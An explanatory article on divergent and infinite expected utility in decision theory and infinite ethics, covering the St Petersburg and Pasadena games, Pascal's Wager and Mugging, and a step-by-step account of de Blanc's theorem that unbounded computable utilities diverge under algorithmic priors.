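# Unbounded utility, divergent expected utility and consequentialism in an infinite universe

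## Two ways infinity enters a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. The rule works as long as the totals are finite, but mathematicians have known that they may not be since 1713, when Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter a coin-tossing game with an infinite average payoff. A related problem arises in ethics if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely much good and bad, because then no finite good deed seems to change how much good there is. In both cases a sum is not finite, and philosophers often discuss the two problems together, but they have different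 causes, and solving one can leave the other unsolved.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Bentham, Mill and the other classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today use it to mean how strongly the agent prefers the outcome, and the philosopher John Broome uses it to mean how good the outcome objectively is. The arithmetic is the same for all three meanings, but the possible solutions to the infinite cases differ.

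A prospect, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Without the umbrella, the walker has a 0.6 probability of getting wet (utility 0) and a 0.4 probability of staying dry with free hands (utility 10), so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. The walker should take the umbrella because that option has the higher expected utility.

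The sizes of these numbers matter, not only their order. Suppose the utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for dry with free hands. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now the better choice. The decision changes because the middle outcome was halfway between the worst and the best in the original numbers and is now only a third of the way up. As with temperature, one can move the zero and change the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without altering any decision, but stretching only part of the scale can change decisions. An infinite value fits badly on such a scale because no finite value lies any positive fraction of the way up to it.

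One argument for maximizing expected utility appeals to the long run. If a gambler repeats the same bet many times and the trials are independent, the average utility per bet will almost certainly be close to the expected utility. This argument is little help with a choice that comes only once, such as whom to marry, and it assumes that the expected utility is finite.

The other answer comes from what decision theorists call representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) started from an agent's preferences among lotteries and imposed a few conditions, or axioms, on them. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, in its entry on rivals to expected utility, there are four:

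- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

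An agent whose preferences obey these axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, with a utility function that its preferences fix except for the zero and the unit. Leonard Savage (1954) derived both a single probability function and a utility function from preferences among acts, instead of taking the probabilities as given. This required stronger assumptions about which acts are available. The theorems do not establish that the agent has any such numbers in its head, and many philosophers doubt one axiom or another. Some theorists also use the axioms to argue that utility must have an upper limit.

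### Adding up infinitely many terms

Finitely many finite numbers always have a finite sum. But when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, we need to define what "adding up" means. Mathematicians look at the partial sums: the first term, the first two together, the first three, and so on. If these eventually stay as close as we like to some number, that number is the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) describes the ways this can succeed or fail, and four short series illustrate them.

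| Series | Partial sums | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, … | converges to 1 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, … | diverges to infinity |
| 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | oscillates and has no sum |
| 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | 1, 0.5, 0.83…, 0.58…, … | converges to about 0.693 in this order |

A series can diverge even if its terms keep shrinking. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows past every finite number, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

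The sum in the last row of the table depends on the order of its terms. Putting two negative terms after each positive one, 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, halves the sum. Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms can be reordered to give any real number. To get 100, we add positive terms until the total passes 100 (it will, since the sum of the positive terms grows without limit), then negative terms until it falls below 100, then positive terms again, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too, and the total converges to 100. Mathematicians call a series of this kind conditionally convergent.

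This is a problem for expected utility because the possible outcomes of a gamble come in no particular order, so the choice should not depend on the order in which their terms are added. The order makes no difference if the positive terms and the negative terms each have a finite sum. We can therefore test a prospect by adding up the utilities of its good outcomes, weighted by probability, and doing the same separately for its bad outcomes. If both sums are finite, so is the expected utility. If only the good side diverges, the expectation is plus infinity; if only the bad side does, it is minus infinity. If both diverge, the expectation is undefined, because it would have to equal ∞ − ∞, which has no single value. For example, removing infinitely many coins from an endless row could leave none, three or infinitely many. The expectation is called divergent if it is plus infinity, minus infinity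 or undefined.

Even an expected utility of plus infinity is of limited use for comparing prospects. Adding one to infinity or halving it still gives infinity, so two prospects with infinite expected utility rank equally, though one may yield more utility than the other in every outcome.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

Suppose that a life of n happy years has utility 1 − 1/2ⁿ. A longer life is always better, but no life reaches 1, so this utility function is bounded. If n happy years have utility n instead, the utility function is unbounded. Each life still has a finite value, but for any number, some life has a value above it. Infinite utility, by contrast, requires a single outcome whose value is infinite, such as an endless happy life. Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of eternal salvation outweighs every worldly loss, relies on such an outcome.

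The standard theory uses real numbers as utilities, which allows unbounded utility but excludes infinite utility. Infinite utility would violate the theory's continuity axiom. Suppose salvation has utility ∞, a pleasant day 1 and nothing at all 0. The axiom requires some mixture of salvation and nothing to be exactly as good as the pleasant day. But any positive probability p of salvation gives an expected utility of p × ∞ = ∞, and a probability of zero gives 0, so no mixture has an expected utility of 1.

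A bounded utility function always has finite expectations, because if every utility lies between −M and M, so does their weighted average. An unbounded one may have infinite expectations, but need not. Suppose outcome n has utility n and probability 1/2ⁿ. The expected utility is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …, which converges to 2, although the utilities have no upper limit. If outcome n instead has utility 2ⁿ, with the same probabilities, every term becomes 1 and the sum is infinite. This is Bernoulli's St Petersburg gamble with the prizes in utility. Whether the sum converges depends on whether the probabilities fall fast enough to offset the growth of the utilities. They do not for an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a computable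 utility function has convergent expectations for such an agent only if it is bounded. His *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) obtained a similar result for agents that choose between whole policies.

### The value of a world

In all these examples, someone assigns a utility directly to each outcome. Many ethical theories instead derive it from the values of the outcome's parts. In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes two ideas in these theories. Aggregationism is the view that the value of a world is something like the sum of the values of its parts. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on whether its consequences increase or decrease value. Together they form aggregative consequentialism, and the best-known example is the utilitarianism that counts pleasure and subtracts pain. The parts that have value are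 called locations of value, and they may be persons, whole lives, single experiences or regions of space and time, depending on the theory.

In a finite world, we can add up everyone's well-being. Three people with well-being 5, 2 and −1 make a world worth 6, and an act that lifts the third person to 0 makes it worth 7. The act adds exactly 1 however many other people exist, even if a billion strangers on other planets make it a tiny part of the whole.

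An infinite world is different, and Bostrom's simplest example shows why. An immortal person could enjoy two units of well-being every day, or one unit every day:

2, 2, 2, 2, …

1, 1, 1, 1, …

Almost anyone would choose the life with two units a day, but ordinary summation cannot rank it higher because both totals are infinite. For the same reason, adding 1 to an infinite total does not change it. This is the source of what Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis, the threatened conclusion that it never matters what anyone does.

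A world with infinitely many locations can still have a finite total value. If the locations' values were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total would be 1. Bostrom therefore supposes that infinitely many locations each have at least some fixed positive value. If infinitely many others fall below some fixed negative value, the world has no total value, because the sum is again ∞ − ∞.

### A divergent gamble and an infinite world

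Infinity can enter a decision in two ways. A prospect may have infinitely many possible outcomes, each with a finite value, so that infinity appears only when we calculate the expected value. Or a single outcome may have infinite value, even before we consider probabilities. Each problem can occur without the other, but the mathematics overlaps enough that Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* applies one method of summation to gambles, unending streams of utility and infinite worlds.

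Suppose a machine, if switched on, will create a universe of 2ⁿ happy people with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each n from 1 upwards, and each life is worth 1. Every universe it could create has a finite population and a finite total value, but the expected utility of switching it on is infinite. Infinity can also enter a decision without a gamble. Suppose someone knows for certain that the universe holds infinitely many people, and can choose whether everyone has well-being 2 or everyone has well-being 1. Each act then has one certain outcome, and the total value of each outcome is infinite.

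Different repairs could work in the two cases. Probabilities add up to 1, so they act as weights that can keep a sum finite if they fall quickly enough. Someone who came to think the machine's larger universes much less likely might get a finite expectation back. A plain sum over locations has no such weights, and changing the odds does not help a person who is certain of the infinite world. Limiting the value of each life does not help either, since no life in that example is worth more than 2. Limiting the value of the whole world would give finite numbers, but that value would no longer be the sum of the values of its parts.

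An outcome can also be infinite in more than one way. In *Infinity in ethics*, Vallentyne and Rubio (2019) distinguish a single bearer of infinite value from a collection of bearers that each have finite value but whose total is infinite or undefined. Pascal's salvation is most naturally read as an infinite good for one person, while Bostrom's cosmos is a collection. Either kind can easily affect ordinary choices. If the walker assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to eternal salvation with or without the umbrella, both acts have infinite expected utility, and the difference between 5 and 4 no longer affects the comparison.

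Bostrom argues that infinite worlds pose a harder problem for ethics than Pascal's Wager poses for an individual. A person who rejects the Wager after careful thought can conclude that they do not value Heaven infinitely, which is a perfectly good reply if reasons for action come from preferences. An aggregationist cannot say the same about a world with infinitely many happy people, because its infinite value follows from the theory rather than from anyone's preferences. This seems right for anyone who insists on plain addition, but it is less clear for someone who holds only that a world's value is "something like" a sum. Most attempts to rank infinite worlds try to use that looser wording.

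## Gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined

In a 1713 letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which a player rolls a die until a six appears. The player wins 1 coin if the six comes on the first roll, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult and only required summing a series, but he never did the sum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Each extra roll doubles the prize and has a 5/6 chance of being needed, so each term in the series for the expected winnings is 5/3 times the one before it, and the total grows without limit.

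Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Ten years later, Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis of the problem in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name.

### The St Petersburg gamble

In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives a prize with utility 2ⁿ.

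| First heads on toss | Probability | Utility of the prize | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

Because the total is infinite, an agent that maximises expected utility should give up any finite amount of utility to play. It would nearly always end up with less than it gave up. A player who gives up 100 units gains only if the first six tosses are all tails, which has a probability of 1 in 64. A player who gives up a million units needs nineteen tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288.

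The philosopher James Joyce pointed out that the gamble is worth more than any prize it offers, because every prize is finite. A player who has just won 1,024 should therefore give up the prize to play again, and should do the same after the next win, however large. Joyce thought this absurd for someone who values gambles only for their prizes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an argument from Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that supports the infinite total using only finite sums. A shortened game that stops after ten tosses and pays nothing if all ten are tails has an expected utility of exactly 10. The full gamble never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth at least 10. The same argument with a thousand tosses shows that it is worth at least 1,000. Someone who values the full gamble at 25 must therefore either reject expected utility for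 an ordinary finite gamble or accept that one gamble can be worth less than another that never pays more.

Algebra leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the gamble has a finite value V. Half the time, the first toss is heads and the player gets 2. Otherwise, the player faces the same gamble with every prize doubled, which should be worth 2V. So V = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies.

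Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this gamble is lying, because no bank has unlimited funds. If the prizes are 2ⁿ dollars but the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, or about $1.07 billion, the expected payment is only $31. But the prizes could instead be pleasant experiences, or days in Heaven, which might not become less valuable as their number grows. The objection also requires the player to be certain that the offer is false, because, as Hájek and Michael Smithson noted, accepting it has infinite expected utility if there is any positive probability that it is genuine.

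### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's reply

Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both considered money prizes and denied that twice as much money is twice as good. Cramér first suggested that nobody gets more pleasure from twenty million coins than from ten million. This puts an upper limit on utility, so the expected utility is finite. He then offered an alternative in which the value of money is its square root, which has no upper limit. With his prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected square root is about 1.71, which makes the game as good as a sure payment of about 2.9 coins.

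Bernoulli used the logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time the money doubles. On this view, going from $1 million to $2 million is worth no more than going from $2 to $4. If the prizes are 2ⁿ dollars, the prize for heads on toss n has utility ln 2ⁿ, or n ln 2, and the expected utility is

½ ln 2 + 2/4 ln 2 + 3/8 ln 2 + … = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) × ln 2 = 2 ln 2.

Since 2 ln 2 = ln 4, the game is exactly as good as a sure $4. Bernoulli instead took the logarithm of the player's total wealth, so a richer player should pay more. Someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $10.95 for the game, and a millionaire up to about $20.88. These prices seem reasonable. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay even $25.

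The repair works for these particular prizes, but in 1934 Karl Menger showed that larger ones bring the problem back. If the prize for heads on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its logarithm is 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …

| First heads on toss | Prize | Logarithm of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.39 | 2 |
| 2 | $54.60 | 4 |
| 3 | $2,981 | 8 |
| 4 | about $8.9 million | 16 |
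| 5 | about $79 trillion | 32 |

The same trick, with prizes of 4ⁿ, gives an infinite expected utility under Cramér's square root. It works for every utility function without an upper limit. For each n, there must be some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, because otherwise 2ⁿ would be an upper limit. A gamble that offers each of these prizes with probability 1/2ⁿ has an infinite expected utility, because every term of the sum is at least 1. However slowly utility rises with money, the prizes can grow fast enough to compensate. If utility has no lower limit, a similar gamble with penalties has an expected utility of minus infinity.

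Bernoulli therefore gave a good explanation of why people would pay little for the original game, but not a general solution. Given Menger's argument, a general solution must either put a limit on utility or deny that a rational agent could ever face a gamble with these probabilities and prizes. It is hard to see how a theory that allows unbounded utility and every possible gamble could avoid the problem.

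### Gambles that tie at infinity

Expected utility cannot distinguish the St Petersburg gamble from gambles that are plainly better or worse. This is a more serious difficulty than the gamble's high value, which one might simply accept.

| Gamble | Terms of the expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | ∞ |
| A ½ chance of St Petersburg, otherwise nothing | ½ + ½ + ½ + … | ∞ |
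| St Petersburg with every prize doubled | 2 + 2 + 2 + … | ∞ |
| St Petersburg with 1 added to every prize | 1½ + 1¼ + 1⅛ + … | ∞ |

Anyone would prefer the gamble to half a chance of it, and doubled prizes to the original ones. But an agent that looks only at expected utility is indifferent among these options, because each has infinite expected utility. It would not pay even a penny to raise its chance of playing from one in a billion to certainty.

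We could add a rule that one gamble is better than another if it pays more however the coin lands. This correctly ranks the last two gambles in the table as better than the first. But suppose we change one prize in the last gamble, which Mark Colyvan called the Petrograd game, so that it pays 1 less than St Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100. The chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The changed game is almost certain to pay more than St Petersburg, but the new rule cannot rank it higher. To handle such cases, decision theorists have proposed rules that compare gambles directly, instead of first giving each one a value.

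The problem also affects ordinary choices. A tiny chance of salvation made the walker's two acts tie. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a stranger will offer a genuine St Petersburg gamble does the same, although in this case no outcome has infinite value. The two acts would tie even if carrying the umbrella made the stranger twice as likely to appear.

### The Pasadena and Altadena games

An infinite expected utility ranks above every finite one, but in *Vexing Expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) described a game, which they called the Pasadena game, whose expected utility cannot be ranked against anything. As in the St Petersburg gamble, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. A second game, Altadena, pays 1 more than Pasadena in every outcome.

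| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena | Altadena | Pasadena's term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 37/5 | 1/5 |

The terms in the last column form the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose total depends on the order of addition. In the order of the tosses, they add up to ln 2, or about 0.69. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, take two positive terms for each negative one and get about 1.04. The terms can be reordered to give any other total. The gains, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, and the losses, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, both grow without limit, so the expectation is undefined.

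Nover and Hájek argue against using the order of the tosses to calculate the game's value. They imagine a set of cards, each showing the payoff for one possible outcome. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game has not changed, so its value should not change either. The game also doesn't need a coin. We could divide a line into segments with lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, arranged in any order, assign one payoff to each, and throw a dart at random at the line. And the player never goes through the outcomes one after another, since only one of them happens.

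Lauwers and Vallentyne think that some sums have a proper order. Suppose that an immortal person's days have the values 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and so on. The total rises without limit if we add the values in the order of the days, but it falls without limit if we count two bad days for each good one. They argue that only the first calculation is relevant, because nobody can live through the second and fourth days without living through the third. This is plausible for days. They also propose restricting the order in which we may add the outcomes of a gamble, but the case for this is weaker, because the player does not live through the outcomes one after another.

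Repeated play does not give the Pasadena game an ordinary expected value either. If someone plays it a large fixed number of times, the average payoff will very probably be close to ln 2. But Kenny Easwaran proved that if play goes on forever, the average will, with probability 1, eventually rise above any number and fall below any number. In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen argue that with unbounded utility, the result for a fixed number of plays is not enough to justify a price of ln 2, because that conclusion depends on ignoring unlikely outcomes, and ignoring different ones can make the game look extremely good or extremely bad.

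The Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so any sensible agent would prefer it. But its expected utility is also undefined, so the standard rule gives no reason to prefer it. If we add up the terms of both games in the same order, Altadena's total is exactly 1 higher whenever the sums are finite. However, expected utility is supposed to give each gamble a value on its own, and the theory doesn't tell us to use the same order for both. As Sprenger and Heesen report, Terrence Fine showed that a standard set of axioms for expected utility even allows an agent to prefer Pasadena. This seems worse than the ties at infinity, because an agent that is indifferent between two St Petersburg gambles might still happen to choose the better one, while these axioms permit a settled preference for a game that is worse in every outcome.

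Even a small chance of playing Pasadena makes an act's expected utility undefined, because multiplying the gains and losses by a small positive number still leaves two infinite sums. Such an act does not rank above even a guaranteed disaster. *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* (2013) shows that the problem can also arise without chance. Even if an agent can predict all of an act's effects, their total value can converge to any number, depending on the order in which they are added. For example, an act might be certain to produce infinitely many goods worth 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and infinitely many harms worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

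### Pascal's Wager

Pascal's Wager, by contrast, involves an infinite prize, eternal salvation, for those who try to believe in God. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets out the payoffs like this, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

If God exists with probability p, wagering for God has expected utility p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂. This is infinite for every positive p, while wagering against God has finite expected utility. The argument is appealing because its conclusion is the same whether p is a half or one in a trillion, so Pascal only has to persuade his reader that p is greater than zero.

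Hájek uses the same arithmetic to show that the argument fails. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy. Its expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. The person could instead roll a die and wager for God only on a six. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* describes a die with a vast number of sides. An atheist who rolls it will almost certainly avoid the trouble of becoming a believer, but gets the same expected utility as someone who wagers for God outright.

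Even without a coin or a die, someone who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer might end up believing in God one day. As long as this has some positive probability, having the beer has infinite expected utility too. So does devil worship, if there is any chance that the worshipper will later convert. Hájek concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid, because even if all its premises are true, every act has the same expected utility, so the argument gives no reason to choose belief.

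Hájek points out that when a person's coin lands tails, their next act still has infinite expected utility, whatever it is, so the calculation never gives them a reason to choose belief. This answers the possible objection that they have lost the chance of an infinite reward and should now wager for God after all.

George Schlesinger proposed a tie-breaker: if several acts have infinite expected utility, choose the one that makes the infinite prize most likely. This seems right. In Jeffrey's earlier example, one act has a 0.99 chance of heaven and another has a 0.01 chance, and it would be strange not to prefer the first. But, as Hájek says, Pascal's argument does not include this principle. The tie-breaker also cannot rank two St Petersburg gambles that differ only in the size of their prizes.

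We could instead give salvation a value large enough to outweigh every earthly good but not so large that a half chance of it is worth as much as certainty. Hájek considers several ways to do this, including some that use infinite numbers with ordinary rules of arithmetic. They make outright belief better than the coin toss. But if half of a value is less than the whole, then twice the value is more, so something could be better than salvation, and Pascal thought that nothing could be. This is a strong objection to the repairs as readings of Pascal, though it matters less to someone who only wants to compare infinite prizes. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) responds to Hájek with a theory of relative utilities.

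The arithmetic becomes still less useful if an infinite loss is also possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a possible god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. If wagering for God has probability p of an infinite reward and probability q of an infinite punishment, its expected utility includes p × ∞ − q × ∞. However small q is, this equals ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

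No value x can be consistently assigned to ∞ − ∞, because adding 1 to the first infinity should raise the answer to x + 1 but leaves that infinity unchanged. Expected utility is therefore undefined both for an act with a 0.99 chance of heaven and a 0.01 chance of hell and for an act with those chances reversed. Schlesinger's tie-breaker would favour the first act, but it does not specify how to weigh a better chance of heaven against a greater risk of hell.

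An act's expected utility can be undefined even without infinite rewards or punishments. Suppose that an act has a tiny chance of leading to a St Petersburg gamble and an equally tiny chance of leading to the same gamble with losses in place of prizes. Every possible outcome is finite, but the expected utility is ∞ − ∞.

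## De Blanc's 2007 theorem on computable environments

In December 2007, Peter de Blanc of Temple University posted *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, which proves that an agent's expected utilities can diverge even if nobody offers it a St Petersburg or Pasadena game. The agent in the proof has tested its environment finitely many times and gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the results. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every act it has not tested diverges.

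In the summer of 2006, de Blanc had discussed a related puzzle with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published a version of it in October 2007 as *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he does not get it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky points out that the stranger's story is unlikely, but that its probability is far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* later retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are strictly finite.

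An agent might find a reason to dismiss this particular stranger. De Blanc's theorem is more general because it concerns all the hypotheses an agent considers, whether or not anyone has made a threat.

### Algorithmic priors

A prior is the probability that an agent gives a hypothesis before it sees any evidence. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple hypotheses, meaning those whose predictions a short computer program can produce. In the version that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes, a hypothesis has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of a program for it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts out about a thousand times less probable.

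Every computable hypothesis gets a positive probability, however complicated it is. This is useful for an agent learning about an unfamiliar world, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Marcus Hutter based AIXI, an idealised AI agent, on this idea. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior.

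The standard version of AIXI maximises a discounted sum of rewards, which has an upper limit if the possible rewards do, so De Blanc's problem does not arise for it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to more general utility functions, partly because designers may want to specify an agent's goals directly instead of training it with rewards. De Blanc's problem arises if such an agent keeps AIXI's broad set of hypotheses but has an unbounded utility function.

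In a later paper, de Blanc gives a simple example of an algorithmic prior. He numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives program n the weight 1/2ⁿ. He then discards the programs that fail to give an answer for some input, and scales up the remaining weights to add up to 1. The probability of a function is the total weight of the programs that compute it.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, because no general method can determine which programs to discard. But we can easily calculate a lower limit. If program n is kept, the function it computes has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, since scaling up can only raise its weight. De Blanc's proof needs only a lower limit of this kind.

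### What the theorem assumes

De Blanc represents the environment as an unknown function h from natural numbers to natural numbers. Each input stands for an act, and the output stands for what the agent observes in response. Suppose the agent has tried inputs 1, 2 and 3 and received 5 each time. The environment might always return 5, or return 5 for the first million inputs and 0 after that, or return 5 for the three tested inputs and an enormous number for every other input. All these functions are computable and fit the evidence, so the agent must take them into account.

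The theorem has four assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability p(f) to every computable function f that has an output for every input and agrees with the tests. It may also consider functions that no program can compute.
- There is a computable function L that gives a lower limit for these probabilities. If program n computes one of the functions f, then 0 < L(n) ≤ p(f).
- The utility U(y) depends only on the output y and is always finite.
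- There is a computable function V, with no upper limit, such that the absolute value of U(y) is always at least V(y).

The last assumption allows U to be uncomputable and most outputs to have no value. For example, V could be 0 everywhere except at powers of ten, where it equals the number of zeros. If U is computable and unbounded, its absolute value can serve as V.

For an untested input k, the expected utility is the sum over all hypotheses:

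EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

De Blanc proves that this sum does not converge, so the only computable utility functions with convergent expectations for such an agent are bounded. De Blanc calls the expected utility of an unbounded function undefined, but the sum is plus infinity if no output has negative utility.

The terms of a convergent series must shrink towards zero, so the expected utility series does not converge if infinitely many hypotheses have terms with an absolute value of at least 1. A hypothesis has such a term when the absolute value of its utility is at least 1 divided by its probability.

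### A function that outgrows every computable function

Choose an untested input k and run every program on it. Some programs stop and give a number, and others run forever. De Blanc defines B(j) as the largest number that any of the first j programs gives. With invented outputs, the first few values might look like this:

| Program | Output on input k | B | Program that holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
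| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | never stops | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 900 | 900 | 4 |
| 5 | never stops | 900 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ | 6 |

De Blanc compares B to the busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó asked what is the most marks a simple computing machine of a given size can leave on a blank tape before it stops. Even small machines can leave very many marks, and the maximum grows with the machine's size faster than any computable function.

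For every computable function g, there are infinitely many j for which B(j) is greater than g(j), although B may stay level for long stretches during which a computable function can overtake it. De Blanc proves this by contradiction. If B exceeded g only finitely many times, we could add a large enough constant to g to get a function F that is greater than B everywhere. F is computable even if we don't know the constant, because some program contains it.

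Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program that uses its own number in its calculations. So some program, with number r, ignores its input and returns F(r). This program is one of the first r programs, so B(r) must be at least F(r). This contradicts the fact that F is greater than B everywhere.

### Turning a large output into a hypothesis

The program that holds the record is not necessarily a hypothesis the agent has to consider. It might contradict the tests or fail to stop on some other input. Its output might also have little utility, since U does not have to rise with every increase in the output. De Blanc deals with all of this by defining a function G, which takes the number of any program n and gives the number of a new program. The new program works as follows:

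1. If the input is one of the tested ones, return the recorded result.
2. Otherwise, run program n on k and wait for its output, M.
3. Calculate V(0), V(1), V(2) and so on until one of them is at least M, and return the first number for which this happens.

Suppose that each of the three tests returned 5, that V(y) is the number of digits in y, and that program n returns 900. The new program returns 5 for inputs 1, 2 and 3. For every other input, it returns 10⁸⁹⁹, the smallest number with 900 digits. The absolute value of the utility at k is therefore at least 900.

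If program n stops, the search in the third step must end, because V has no upper limit. The new program then gives an output for every input and agrees with all the tests, so the agent must assign it a positive probability. There are finitely many tests, so the program can contain a list of their results even if the true environment is uncomputable.

G is computable because it only has to write the new program, not run it. If program n never stops on k, the new program never stops on any untested input, so it is not one of the agent's hypotheses. De Blanc's statement that G always produces a compatible hypothesis is therefore slightly too strong. This does not affect the proof, because the proof uses only the hypotheses that G makes from record holders, and a record holder must stop on k.

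### The chain of inequalities

To compare these utilities with the probabilities, de Blanc defines another function, q. For each n up to j, he takes 1/L(G(n)), where L(G(n)) is the lower limit on the probability of the new hypothesis. He sets q(j) to the largest of these numbers, rounded up, so q never falls as j increases.

This definition has a gap that the paper does not mention. If program n never stops on k, the theorem assumes nothing about L(G(n)), so it could be zero or negative. We can skip any n for which L(G(n)) is not positive, and set q(j) to 1 if none are left. A program can check whether a fraction is positive, so q is still computable. We never skip a record holder, because it leads to a genuine hypothesis, for which L must be positive.

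Since q is computable, B(j) is greater than q(j) for infinitely many j. Take one such j, let u be the record holder among the first j programs, and let f be the hypothesis that G makes from it. Then:

|U(f(k))| ≥ B(j) > q(j) ≥ q(u) ≥ 1/L(G(u)) ≥ 1/p(f)

The first step follows from the way G makes f, and the second from the choice of j. The third holds because u is at most j and q never decreases. The fourth follows from the definition of q, and the last holds because L is a lower bound on the probability. Multiplying both ends by p(f) gives p(f) × |U(f(k))| ≥ 1, so f contributes a term of at least 1 in absolute value.

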